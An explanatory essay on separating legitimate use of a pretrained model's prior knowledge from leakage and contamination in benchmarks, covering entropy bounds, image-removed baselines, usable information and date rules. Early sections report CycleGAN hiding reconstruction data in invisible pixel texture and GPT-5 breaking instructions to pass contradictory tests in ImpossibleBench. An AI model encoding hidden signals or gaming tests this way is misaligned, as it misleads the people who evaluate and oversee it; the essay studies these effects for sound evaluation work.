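# When a pretrained model's prior knowledge counts as legitimate inference and when it counts as leakage

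## Why success on an unsolvable task suggested cheating, and what pretraining changes

A machine-learning task is underdetermined when its input fits several answers equally well. A model that consistently picks the right one must have information from somewhere else. Researchers have usually taken such success as a sign that the answer had leaked into the input or the training data. But developers first train large models on a vast range of text and images, and what the models retain may settle questions that the input leaves open. Before discounting a model's success, people who design and interpret tests therefore have to decide which of that knowledge it may use.

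### A roof that the map did not show

The example that made the problem vivid is CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. It learns to turn one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras or aerial photographs into street maps, without training on matched pairs. For the maps, one network (a generator) makes a map from a photograph, and a second generator makes a photograph from a map. Two further networks learn to tell generated pictures from real ones, and the generators are trained to make pictures that these networks classify as real. This training alone does not ensure that a map matches its photograph, since a generator could turn every photograph into a convincing map of somewhere else. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which penalizes any difference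 between the original photograph and the one the second generator makes from the map.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then tried it on a photograph from outside the training data. The photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The first generator turned it into a map with a solid grey roof. The second generator rebuilt the photograph from this map, with the dots in their original places. Yet one map fits a vast number of aerial photographs, which differ in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree.

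To find where the dots came from, Chu and colleagues boosted the local contrast of the generated map, which revealed a fine texture in areas that look blank. They then added random noise to the map. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, disturbed the rebuilt photograph nearly as much as any stronger noise did. Smoother noise, which varies over several pixels and leaves the finest grain intact, had little effect. They also edited a tree into a grass field at two different spots, recorded the pixel changes that each tree caused in the map, and added both sets of changes to the original map. The photograph rebuilt from this map contained both trees.

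In their simplest and most telling test, Chu and colleagues saved the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail. The reconstruction failed, even though the map looked almost the same. If the second generator had been using the streets and outlines, or general knowledge of what roofs look like, compression should have made little difference.

The model learned to hide information without being programmed to, because the cycle penalty rewards a faithful reconstruction, the other networks reward a map that looks real, and a faint signal in the pixels satisfies both. Chu and colleagues wrote that the model learns to "cheat", in quotation marks. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) reported the same behaviour in other cycle-consistent methods and described two defences that made the reconstruction depend more on the visible translation. By 2024, the hiding was familiar enough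 for Wu's new method, *StegoGAN*, to exploit it.

In a 2022 talk at the Virtual AI Safety Camp, Jan Czechowski gave CycleGAN as a small real-life example of a model that meets its stated goal in a way its designers did not want. He asked whether other training tasks demand something impossible without cheating, and whether a general rule for changing such tasks could remove the incentive to cheat.

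A later project, *ImpossibleBench* (2025), deliberately builds such tasks by giving coding problems tests that contradict the instructions. A model can pass only by breaking the instructions, which OpenAI's GPT-5 did on 54.0% of one set of problems. No knowledge of the world would let a model pass these tests honestly. The roof problem is different because it has a correct answer, which somebody who knew the building could supply.

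### Measuring what the input leaves open

Let X be the task input, meaning everything the model receives for one task, and let Y be the target, the answer that scores as correct. For the second CycleGAN generator, Y is the photograph and X is the map as the generator's designers understood it, with streets, outlines and flat areas of colour. The texture in the map's pixels is a hidden channel, a route by which information about the target reaches the model without the designers intending it. This texture was in the same file as the map, so if every pixel value counts as part of X, the input very nearly determined the answer.

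Entropy, written H(Y), measures uncertainty in bits. It is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions that it takes to pin down Y:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the probability of each possible answer. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once X is known. If it is zero, the input settles the answer. If it is large, the target is underdetermined, and a predictor with nothing but X must often be wrong. (Entropy credits the predictor with unlimited powers of analysis; a variant called usable information counts only what a given class of models can extract.)

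Fano's inequality says how often. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state it for any unknown quantity and any estimate of it. Combined with the fact that processing X cannot add information about Y, it gives, for a predictor that relies on X alone,

H(Y|X) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(M − 1)

Here M is the number of possible answers, e is the share of wrong predictions, and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability e. Scarlett and Cevher explain the right-hand side as two questions put to someone who has seen the prediction. The first is whether the prediction is correct, which carries h(e) bits of uncertainty. The second is which of the other M − 1 answers is true if the prediction is wrong. This adds at most log₂(M − 1) bits, and it arises only in a fraction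 e of cases.

Suppose a map leaves 16 roof patterns open, all equally likely. Then H(Y|X) is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, and a guess succeeds 6.25% of the time. Now suppose a model is right 90% of the time over many such roofs. With e = 0.1, the right-hand side comes to 0.469 + 0.391 = 0.86 bits. That is the most uncertainty that can remain for a predictor with this record, yet the map leaves 4. The model must therefore have at least

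4 − 0.86 = 3.14 bits

per roof, on average, from somewhere other than the map. A model that is right half the time needs at least 1.05 bits, and one that is right 99% of the time needs 3.88.

The calculation requires several cases in a row, because guessing would get a single roof right one time in 16 but five in a row only about once in a million attempts. It also depends on the 16 patterns being equally likely. If four roofs in five were plain grey, a model could score 80% by answering "plain grey" every time, and an observer who had assumed equal odds would wrongly infer a leak.

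Even with the odds right, the bound shows that extra information exists but not where it came from, because the formula includes only the number of alternatives and the error rate. The 3.14 bits could have come from a signal in the pixels, a file name, an answer key or familiarity with the building.

### What pretraining adds

Few of those origins were possible for CycleGAN. Zhu and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on 1,096 map images from in and around New York City. They divided the area at a line of latitude, trained on one side and tested on the other, with a buffer between them so that no training pixel appeared in the test set. The networks could learn what New York roofs tend to look like, but had no chance to learn the dots on a particular roof in the test area. Because there were few other explanations, a precise reconstruction pointed to a hidden channel, which the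 JPEG test confirmed.

Pretraining removes that simplicity. In this first, broad stage of training, a model learns to predict or reproduce huge quantities of text, images or both, before its developers adapt it to particular uses. Anthropic describes the training data for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model as a mix of publicly available material from the internet, public and private datasets, and other sources such as synthetic data from other models. What a model learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets. Weights can hold only a limited amount, so no model keeps everything, and it is hard to tell from outside what a given model has kept.

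The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data, so it at least limits how recent the information in the weights can be. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a page of developer documentation, lists both a training data cutoff for that model and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and dependable. Both fall in June 2026. The weights should contain nothing about a building finished that autumn unless somebody had published the plans before the cutoff.

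A pretrained model given the roof map could get the missing information from several sources that don't look like cheating. It may have read a description of the building, seen a photograph of it in training, or learned how people in that town roof their houses. Developers now advertise this kind of knowledge. Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*, presents "advanced world knowledge" as a selling point of Google's image generator.

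In *GeoFidelity-Bench*, Tan (2026) measured how much six image generators knew about particular places. The generators produced street scenes for 112 named street blocks in 25 cities, given only the names of the street, neighbourhood, city and country. Software then compared each picture with real photographs of the requested block and of up to four others, normally including two in the same city. The generated pictures came closest to the right block 40% of the time, compared with 86% for real photographs of it. When Tan substituted the street and neighbourhood names of a different block, the rate fell only to 34%, about what choosing at random among three blocks in the right city would give. These generators had learned what cities look like but rather little about individual streets. All six date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may know more.

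A model can use the knowledge in its weights to produce an answer by recall or by inference. Recall means producing an answer because it, or a close copy, was in the training data. Inference means working the answer out from the task input and general knowledge without having seen it. For example, a model might recall a roof from a photograph in its training data, or infer it from the street plan and the local building style.

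A model may estimate a building's construction date from its appearance or recall it from pretraining. In *Beyond Memorization*, Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 55,546 photographs of buildings and tested whether models could estimate the year of construction. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came within five years for 24% of buildings whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 100 views in a year, and for 58% of those with more than 100,000. Image models that the team trained for the task did slightly worse on the famous buildings, so famous buildings do not seem to be easier to date from their architecture. Szu-Tu and colleagues conclude that Gemini was probably relying on memorized associations. That is the natural explanation for the gap, but the gap does not show how the model reached any particular date.

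Recall is a particular concern when the stored material is the test itself. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) points out that these need not be exact copies. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on text to which they had added 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. They measured how well each model predicted the reference solutions, and used the models trained without any copies to estimate the prediction error that would remain even with unlimited computing power. Almost all the models trained with a single copy had a lower error than this estimate.

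This is the roof argument with the estimated floor in place of H(Y|X), but here the experimenters knew where the extra information came from because they had planted it. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models' scores fell to those of uncontaminated models, which suggests word-for-word recall. But the uncontaminated models had solved almost none of the original problems, so the result shows the effect of contamination only on models that cannot do the mathematics.

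Contamination is the presence of test material in the training data, which a thorough enough search could in principle establish. Leakage is the use of information about the target that the predictor should not have had, so calling something leakage is a judgement. Either can occur without the other. The CycleGAN signal leaked without contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on ten or fewer copies of a test, and those models still solved hardly any of its problems, so contamination barely improved their answers.

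Defining a legitimate information set K makes this judgement explicit. K is the knowledge, beyond the task input, that a model may use without anyone discounting its success. We then compare the model's score with H(Y|X,K), the uncertainty about Y that remains given the input X and the permitted knowledge K. Adding to K can lower this uncertainty and, on average, never raises it.

In the example with 16 roof patterns, the model is right 90% of the time. How much of that score needs explaining depends on K, even when the model, the map and the score stay the same. If K is empty, 3.14 bits need explaining. If builders in this town use only two of the patterns, equally often, and K includes this custom, H(Y|X,K) is 1 bit, and a model that chooses between the two patterns needs only 0.53 bits from outside K to reach 90%. If K includes a photograph of the building, H(Y|X,K) is zero, so the score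 needs no further explanation and the remaining errors look avoidable.

The mathematics does not determine what belongs in K, and there are four main views. On the strictest view, only the task input should count, so K is empty and a restored roof earns no credit beyond what the map supports. A far more permissive view allows anything that was available before the date of the prediction, including photographs of the building. An intermediate view allows whatever the model could have known without seeing the item itself, such as the town's roofing customs but not a photograph of the building. The fourth view treats knowledge as part of skill, and what belongs in K then depends on the claim someone wants the score to support.

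## The view that only the task input should count

A hospital choosing software to read chest X-rays might compare models by how well they answer questions about X-rays. If the winning model would have given the same answers with no X-ray attached, its score is poor evidence of how it will handle a patient whose X-ray shows something unexpected. The answers may have come from sound medical statistics or from clues in the wording, but the difference doesn't matter for the hospital's purpose. If someone offers a score as evidence that a model reads images or documents, the answers have to come from those images or documents.

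That is the strongest argument for leaving K empty, but it applies only to claims of this kind. The researchers who make it do not object to prior knowledge in general. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that leading models answer many questions about images they never received. They say they are not claiming that models never use images, and that their results do not bear on how the models reason about text. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) show that prior knowledge misleads models when they count things in pictures, but they accept that the same knowledge helps with other tasks.

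### Answering without the image

The usual check is an input-removed baseline, the model's score after the tester removes the part of the input that should matter. Asadi and colleagues ran it on Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 with six benchmarks. VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and expert-level medicine, respectively. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME cover academic subjects and video. Each model answered each question once with the images and once without. The instructions referred to an image both times, and the models were not told when it was missing.

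Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

These percentages make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because they include lucky guesses. Every VQA-RAD question that Asadi and colleagues used has a yes-or-no answer, so a model that scores 80% with images could guess at random without them and still keep 63% of its accuracy. The percentages also vary a good deal by model. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro work out at only 47–55% on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. But luck does not explain everything. GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images, while guessing among four options would give 25%. Those questions had already been filtered to remove ones that text-only models could solve.

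Asadi and colleagues took a small text-only version of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion weights, and trained it further on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions held back from training, this model beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its pretraining data probably didn't include the questions. The model had presumably learned patterns in the wording of the benchmark's questions and answers. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 examples of that wording, so the comparison doesn't measure medical skill, but the result shows that a model can get the top score on this benchmark without access to the X-rays.

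Having experts pick questions that need the image does not solve the problem. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* benchmark questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66% right with the image and 38% without it, against 20% for guessing. When the team replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, the score without the image fell to 20%, so the original wrong options had evidently been helping. These sets of options may have been in the model's training data, since many of the cases are online, or the model may have been good at ruling options out.

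The result of an input-removed baseline also depends on the wording of the prompt. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 three of the benchmarks again without images, but told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy dropped on all three. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it had done better without this notice in 23 and worse in 5. Testers who announce that the image is missing will therefore probably undercount the questions a model can answer without it. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model behaving as though it has an image picks up cues that it does not use when openly guessing, though they did not establish the mechanism. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that models sometimes answer straight from the text and sometimes build an internal representation of an image that isn't there.

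Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. The tester runs all the models being compared without images, deletes every question that any of them gets right, and scores the models with images on the remaining questions. With three models, this deleted between 74% and 77% of the questions in each of MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. Eight of the nine scores fell, and the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

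Lucky guesses could account for much of that deletion. If three models each guess at random among five options, at least one will be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule with five models. The rule flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% that pure guessing would flag. It flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare.

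B-Clean also keeps the questions whose wording steers models towards a wrong answer. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after cleaning, which is below the 20% it would get by guessing, so the cleaned score is hardly a fair measure of how well it reads microscope images. Asadi and colleagues recommend using cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

Repeated trials deal with lucky guesses better. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a filter for multiple-choice law questions. It shows a model only the answer options, eight times in random orders, and rejects the item if the model picks correctly at least five times. The model was right all eight times on 1,419 items, whereas random guessing would be expected to produce 0.2 such items. For image benchmarks, *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) averages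 over several models instead, and drops a question if their mean score without the image is two-thirds or more.

### How much the image adds

A benchmark can contain many questions that need the image even if some do not, so it helps to measure how much the image contributes. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions from ten sources, with and without the images. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

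| Benchmark | Images | Without image | With image | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | documents | 12% | 89% | 77 |
| TextVQA | photographs containing text | 9% | 84% | 75 |
| InfographicVQA | infographics | 34% | 88% | 54 |
| VQA-RAD | chest X-rays | 31% | 67% | 36 |
| PathVQA | pathology | 28% | 46% | 18 |
| ReXVQA | chest X-rays | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| Video-MMMU | video frames | 39% | 49% | 11 |
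| MMMU-Pro | academic subjects | 6% | 10% | 4 |
| MicroVQA | microscopy | 57% | 60% | 3 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | medical images | 41% | 43% | 1 |

(Rounding explains why some gains differ slightly from the gap between the columns.)

The large gains at the top of the table are easy to believe, because nobody can guess the total on an invoice they have not seen. The small gains at the bottom are less reliable. Ahmed and colleagues capped the length of the answers, which cut some of them short, and GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the image-free questions. The cap is probably why the models scored only 10% on MMMU-Pro even with images, whereas the three models that Asadi and colleagues used to clean that benchmark scored 68–81%. On MedXpertQA-MM, where the table shows a gain of one point, Asadi and colleagues' counts imply that images raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 38% to 78%. How much an image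 adds therefore depends on the model and the test conditions as well as the questions.

Ahmed and colleagues also offer an explanation of why models answer without looking. Training penalizes a model according to how little probability it gives to the correct answer. On average, the best model that ignores the image does worse than the best model that uses it by exactly

H(Y|question) − H(Y|question, image)

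If the wording of the questions nearly determines the answers, this difference is close to zero, and training does little to make a model use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to handle them.

Their remedy is to add such questions. They first train the part of the model that connects images to text, so that it matches each question with its correct image. Then they pair each question in turn with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and train the model to answer only when the image is correct and to decline otherwise. Before this training, ten base models answered 45–88% of the questions paired with blank or wrong images as though the image supported the answer. Across 15 training runs, the rate fell to 3–18%. Training one of these models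 on correct images alone raised its rate from 45% to 96%.

But a model trained this way sometimes refuses to answer when it has the right image. In four training runs of one model, such refusals rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%. The model still answered 24% of the questions that came with a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, leaves the model unchanged and screens its answers, partly by checking how well the image matches the question. This cut the rate of unsupported answers in 14 models from 57–75% to 6–7%.

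A model should decline to answer when an image fails to upload, but this behaviour undermines the input-removed baseline as a test. A model that refuses every question without an image will score close to zero on the baseline, even if it relies heavily on prior knowledge when an image is present. In Gu and colleagues' test, the older model GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images, well below chance, mainly because it often refused to answer.

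### Usable information

A better baseline would come from a model that does as well as it can without the input. The theory of usable information supplies one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set of models V, called the predictive family. Write f[x](y) for the probability that a model f gives to the answer y when it receives the input x, and ∅ for a blank input. The uncertainty that remains for the best model in the family is

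H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

with H_V(Y|∅) defined in the same way for blank inputs. The usable information in the input is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The family V has to include models that ignore their input, so that receiving an input never makes predictions worse. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary, entropy-based information. Xu and colleagues use encryption to show why restricting V matters. An encrypted message contains as much ordinary information as the plain text, because unlimited computing power could decode it, but a language model can use almost none of that information.

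Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turn this into a recipe and extend it to single questions. Take two copies of a pretrained model. Fine-tune one (train it further) on inputs with their correct answers, and call the result g′. Fine-tune the other on the same answers with every input blank, and call it g. Then give both copies questions that neither has trained on. The pointwise usable information for an input x with the correct answer y is

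PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

The average of this value over all the questions estimates I_V(X → Y). If the copy with the input gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the copy without it gives 0.1, the value is log₂(0.8/0.1), or 3 bits. If the probabilities are 0.1 with the input and 0.2 without, the value is −1 bit, and the model would have done better without the input on that question.

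Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the measure to SNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For BERT, an early language model, the full pairs carried between 1.06 and 1.31 bits of usable information per question, depending on the correct answer. The second sentence alone carried 0.55 to 0.59 bits, about half as much, although one sentence should reveal almost nothing about the answer when the task is to compare two.

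For questions about images, the baseline should lose the image but keep the question. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, provide the version needed:

I_V(image → Y | question) = H_V(Y|question) − H_V(Y|question, image)

This again takes two fine-tuned copies, one given only the questions and one given both the questions and the images. It is the quantity in Ahmed and colleagues' argument, restricted to what a particular family of models can extract. Because the question-only copy has been trained to answer without images, a missing image should not make it refuse, and the tester does not need to hide that the image is missing. However, the tester needs access to the weights and plenty of similar questions to train on, and the result holds only for that family of models and that kind of question.

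### The knowledge that reading requires

If K were literally empty, nobody could do the task. Reading an X-ray, for example, requires knowledge that is not in the task input. The image is a grid of brightness values, and to call a white patch pneumonia, a reader has to know what lungs look like and what disease does to them. The reader also has to know the language to understand the question.

Usable information has the same problem. Its value depends on the choice of V, and finding the best model in V requires a large set of solved examples, which also provide knowledge about the task.

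A defender of the strict view has to allow whatever knowledge is needed to read the input, and then say where reading stops. A radiologist who knows that pneumonia is more likely in a patient with a fever and a productive cough will look at a faint shadow differently, and it would be odd to call that cheating. But a model that answers "pneumonia" whenever the text mentions a fever and a cough is using the same fact without reading the X-ray.

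### An input that works as a lookup key

A harder objection is that some inputs identify the answer without containing it. Suppose the task is to give a company's closing share price on a past date, and the input is the company's name and the date. Only one price is correct, but anyone who doesn't remember it faces thousands of possibilities.

As with the roof, whether this target is underdetermined depends on what the solver already knows. H(Y|X,K) is zero if K includes the full record of prices and large otherwise. Anyone who holds the strict view must therefore decide what the solver knows before defining the view's central term.

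Usable information is misleading here. Suppose a model has memorized the price and assigns it a probability of 1/2 when given the name and date, but 1/1,024 when given nothing. By the formula, the input then provides log₂(512), or 9 bits, even though it only triggered recall and doesn't contain the price. The input-removed baseline has the same flaw, because the model would succeed with the name and date and fail without them whether it recalled the price or worked it out.

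Images can also act as keys, as the photographs of famous buildings in Szu-Tu and colleagues' study probably did. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair had an ordinary picture and an altered one that differed only in the number of some feature, such as the ears on a rabbit with four instead of two. Sixteen models counted the feature correctly in 91.6% of the ordinary pictures but only 49.5% of the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number for that subject.

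Removing the subject's name from the question, so that "parrot" became "animal", made almost no difference. The models were recognizing the subject in the picture and then answering from what they already knew about it. A baseline that removes the input could easily miss this. If a tester asks how many ears "this animal" has and supplies no picture, the model has little basis for an answer. With a picture of an ordinary rabbit it answers "two", and the tester would attribute that answer to the picture whether or not the model counted the ears.

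Defenders of the strict view can reply by limiting it to a named part of the input. The tester decides which part the claim is about, keeps everything else the same, and measures what that part adds. In CounterCount the named part is the ears. Suppose the claim is instead that a model can judge a company's value from its annual report. Then the named part is the text of the report, and the quantity to measure is

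I_V(report → Y | name, date)

Both copies of the model receive the name and the date. If these are enough for the model to recall the price, both copies can do so, and the recalled price adds nothing to the difference. On this version of the view, K is no longer empty, because it contains whatever the model needs to understand the report. The model gets no credit for an answer it would have reached without the report.

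The narrower view is much easier to defend, but it has drawbacks. A model that remembers every price gains nothing from the reports, so it scores zero even if it reads them very well. The named part of the input can also sometimes trigger recall itself. An X-ray that appeared in the training data next to its diagnosis may lead the model to recall that diagnosis, and supplying the rest of the input to both copies does not prevent this. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything in their altered pictures except the feature to be counted, to make the subject harder for the models to recognize. Accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, and they note that the shape of a leg or a feather is often enough to identify the animal.

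Changing the named part works better because no model has a stored answer for a four-eared rabbit. Gu and colleagues did something similar with 40 medical questions, replacing each picture with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They acknowledge that the new pictures may have differed in difficulty, so recall may not explain the whole drop.

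## The view that anything available before the prediction date may be used

The permissive view limits K only by date. If a model makes its prediction at time t, K contains everything that was available up to t and nothing from afterwards. The model therefore gets full credit for predictions that rely on its memory of earlier data, whereas the strict view gives it none. An investor who pays for share-price forecasts, for example, does not mind whether the forecaster studied the latest annual report or remembers ten years of prices, provided that the forecast came before the price.

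### No time machines

This rule is older than language models. Data miners, who build predictive models from business and hospital records, worked it out after leaks had spoiled several competitions. The usual reference is *Leakage in Data Mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, 2011; extended in 2012). In that paper, a feature (a piece of information the model receives) is legitimate for a target if the client, meaning whoever will use the predictions, can observe it for the purpose of inferring that target. Leakage occurs when the model uses any feature that is not legitimate.

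What the client can observe differs from problem to problem, but for predictions about the future one requirement always holds. Nobody has a time machine, so a feature x can be legitimate for a target y only if it comes first:

t(x) < t(y)

Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, had already given a working version of this rule. The model predicts at time t, and the outcome becomes fixed at t + Δt. Everything in the model's input must date from t or earlier, and no later update may have altered it. The second condition is harder to satisfy, because hospitals and companies constantly revise their databases.

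Training examples can also leak. Kaufman and colleagues call their remedy learn-predict separation. Each training example may contain only features that are legitimate for its own target, and the examples must be legitimate for every target in the test. For instance, a model that will be tested on March's patients can learn from February's, but only from what doctors knew about each patient before that patient's outcome.

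Rosset and Perlich saw what happens otherwise when their team won the 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition. Siemens supplied data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had breast cancer, and competitors ranked suspicious spots in mammograms by how likely they were to be malignant. The team noticed that the patients' ID numbers, which should have been unrelated to cancer, fell into three ranges. Of the 254 patients with IDs below 20,000, 36% had cancer. Of the 414 with IDs between 100,000 and 500,000, only 1% did. The other 1,044 had IDs above 4,000,000. Of these, only 21 had IDs below 4,870,000, including all 18 who had cancer. The same pattern held in the test data, so the team added the ID to its model as a feature. The organizers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases.

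A hospital could not use that pattern to diagnose new patients. Rosset and colleagues argue, however, that an ID can be legitimate evidence. If the ID ranges had matched regions with different cancer rates, the region would have been fair evidence. The ID leaks the diagnosis when patients end up in a range because they have cancer. A tester applying the date rule therefore has to know how a record was created as well as when.

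Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found similar mistakes across the sciences. They distinguish eight types of leakage in three groups:

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Training and test data are not properly separate | No test set; preparing both sets together; choosing features with the help of the test set; duplicates across the two sets |
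| Illegitimate features | Information the model should not have, such as a stand-in for the outcome |
| Test data do not match the cases that the claim is about | Training on data from the future; related cases in both sets, such as two samples from one patient; biased choice of test cases |

One study in the second group predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide this group, because judging whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the field.

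Kapoor and Narayanan's survey counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts come from reviews that found errors, so they do not measure how common leakage is overall. Leakage can also change a field's conclusions. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, but Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and found no substantial advantage.

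Using only information available before the prediction date is necessary for a legitimate forecast but not sufficient, because several of the eight types of leakage have nothing to do with time. For example, a model tested on second samples from patients in its training data may break no date rule, yet its score is little evidence of how well it would perform on new patients.

### When the training data becomes part of the predictor

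Learn-predict separation applies to all of a pretrained model's training data, since the model learned from every document in it. The tester did not choose those documents and usually cannot inspect them.

A recent formal version of the rule makes the cost clear. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) concerns forecasts of students' results from their activity in online courses. For each cutoff t, the procedure deletes all later records before it combines or summarizes anything. It then finds the latest timestamp τ(r) among the records r behind each group of features, and stops the run unless

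max τ(r) ≤ t

If r also ranges over a pretrained model's training data, the maximum must be at or after the training cutoff. A model with a cutoff in June 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1, then could not make a legitimate forecast as of 2024, even if the tester carefully dated the documents in the prompt. The tester would have to ask about events after the cutoff or use a model trained only on older text.

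Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, give an example of how such a model can be wrong, or right for the wrong reason. In April 2020 Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory as false and removed posts that repeated it. On 27 May 2021 it allowed them again, because the idea of a laboratory origin had begun to attract serious attention. The task input X, the claim itself, was the same on both dates, but K had grown. A model judging the claim today might work from what a fact-checker could have read in April 2020, or it might recall what happened later. Lu and Setiawan point out that an ordinary accuracy score counts both as success, and then try to measure the difference.

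The example also shows that the answer needs a date. Facebook changed its policy before anyone had settled where the virus came from. Whoever scores the model has to decide whether Y is the verdict the evidence supported in 2020 or the one it supports now.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, ask when an economist can trust a model's score without knowing what was in its training data. They describe a language model as a training procedure that turns a dataset into a text generator, which makes the dataset part of the predictor. Their condition for "no training leakage" is, in slightly simplified notation,

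E[ Σ D_r · ( P(T_r = t_r | D_r = 1) / P(T_r = t_r) − 1 ) · loss_r ] = 0

The sum runs over all the texts r that the claim is about. D_r is 1 if the researcher picks text r for the test and 0 if not. T_r records whether the text was in the training data, t_r is the actual value of T_r, and loss_r is the size of the model's error on the text. The bracket measures how strongly being in the test is associated with being in the training data. The score is biased if the two are associated and the model makes smaller errors on texts it was trained on.

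Suppose a model has seen half of all the bills in a collection, and wrongly predicts the fate of 5% of those and 35% of the others. Its true error rate is 20%. A researcher picks well-known bills, of which the model has seen 80%. The bracket is 0.8/0.5 − 1 = 0.6 for the bills it has seen and 0.2/0.5 − 1 = −0.6 for the rest. Averaged over the collection, the bias is

0.5 × 0.6 × 5% + 0.5 × (−0.6) × 35% = −9 percentage points

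and the researcher measures an error rate of 11%.

Ludwig and colleagues describe several ways to meet the condition. Researchers can test on documents published after the model's weights were released, on confidential documents that never entered any public collection, or on a random sample from a complete collection. The random sample shows how the condition differs from the date rule. In the example, the model would have read half the sampled bills, but the sample would still give the correct error rate for the collection, 20%. The better estimate for next year's bills, none of which the model has seen, is 35%.

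Ludwig and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. From a short description, the model correctly predicted 91.2% of outcomes in the House of Representatives. They attribute this to leakage, but only 7.4% of the bills passed the House, so answering "fail" every time would have scored 92.6%. Their other test is more convincing. Given the first half of each description, GPT-4o completed 344 of them word for word, and telling it to ignore anything after the bill's introduction reduced this only to 330. Reciting a description does not prove that the model remembered the vote, though the database containing the descriptions also lists the votes. A result they cite from Sarkar and Vafa shows hindsight more clearly. When asked to predict companies' risks from late-2019 earnings calls, Meta's Llama 2 mentioned Covid-19 in more than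 a quarter of cases.

### The limit that deployment imposes

The best reason for using the prediction date as the limit is that real use imposes the same limit. A model that forecasts next month's inflation has to answer before the statisticians publish the figure. It can use everything published before it answers, and no user would want it to use less. A test with the same limit therefore measures the performance the user will get. A stricter limit would make the score too low, and a looser one would make it too high.

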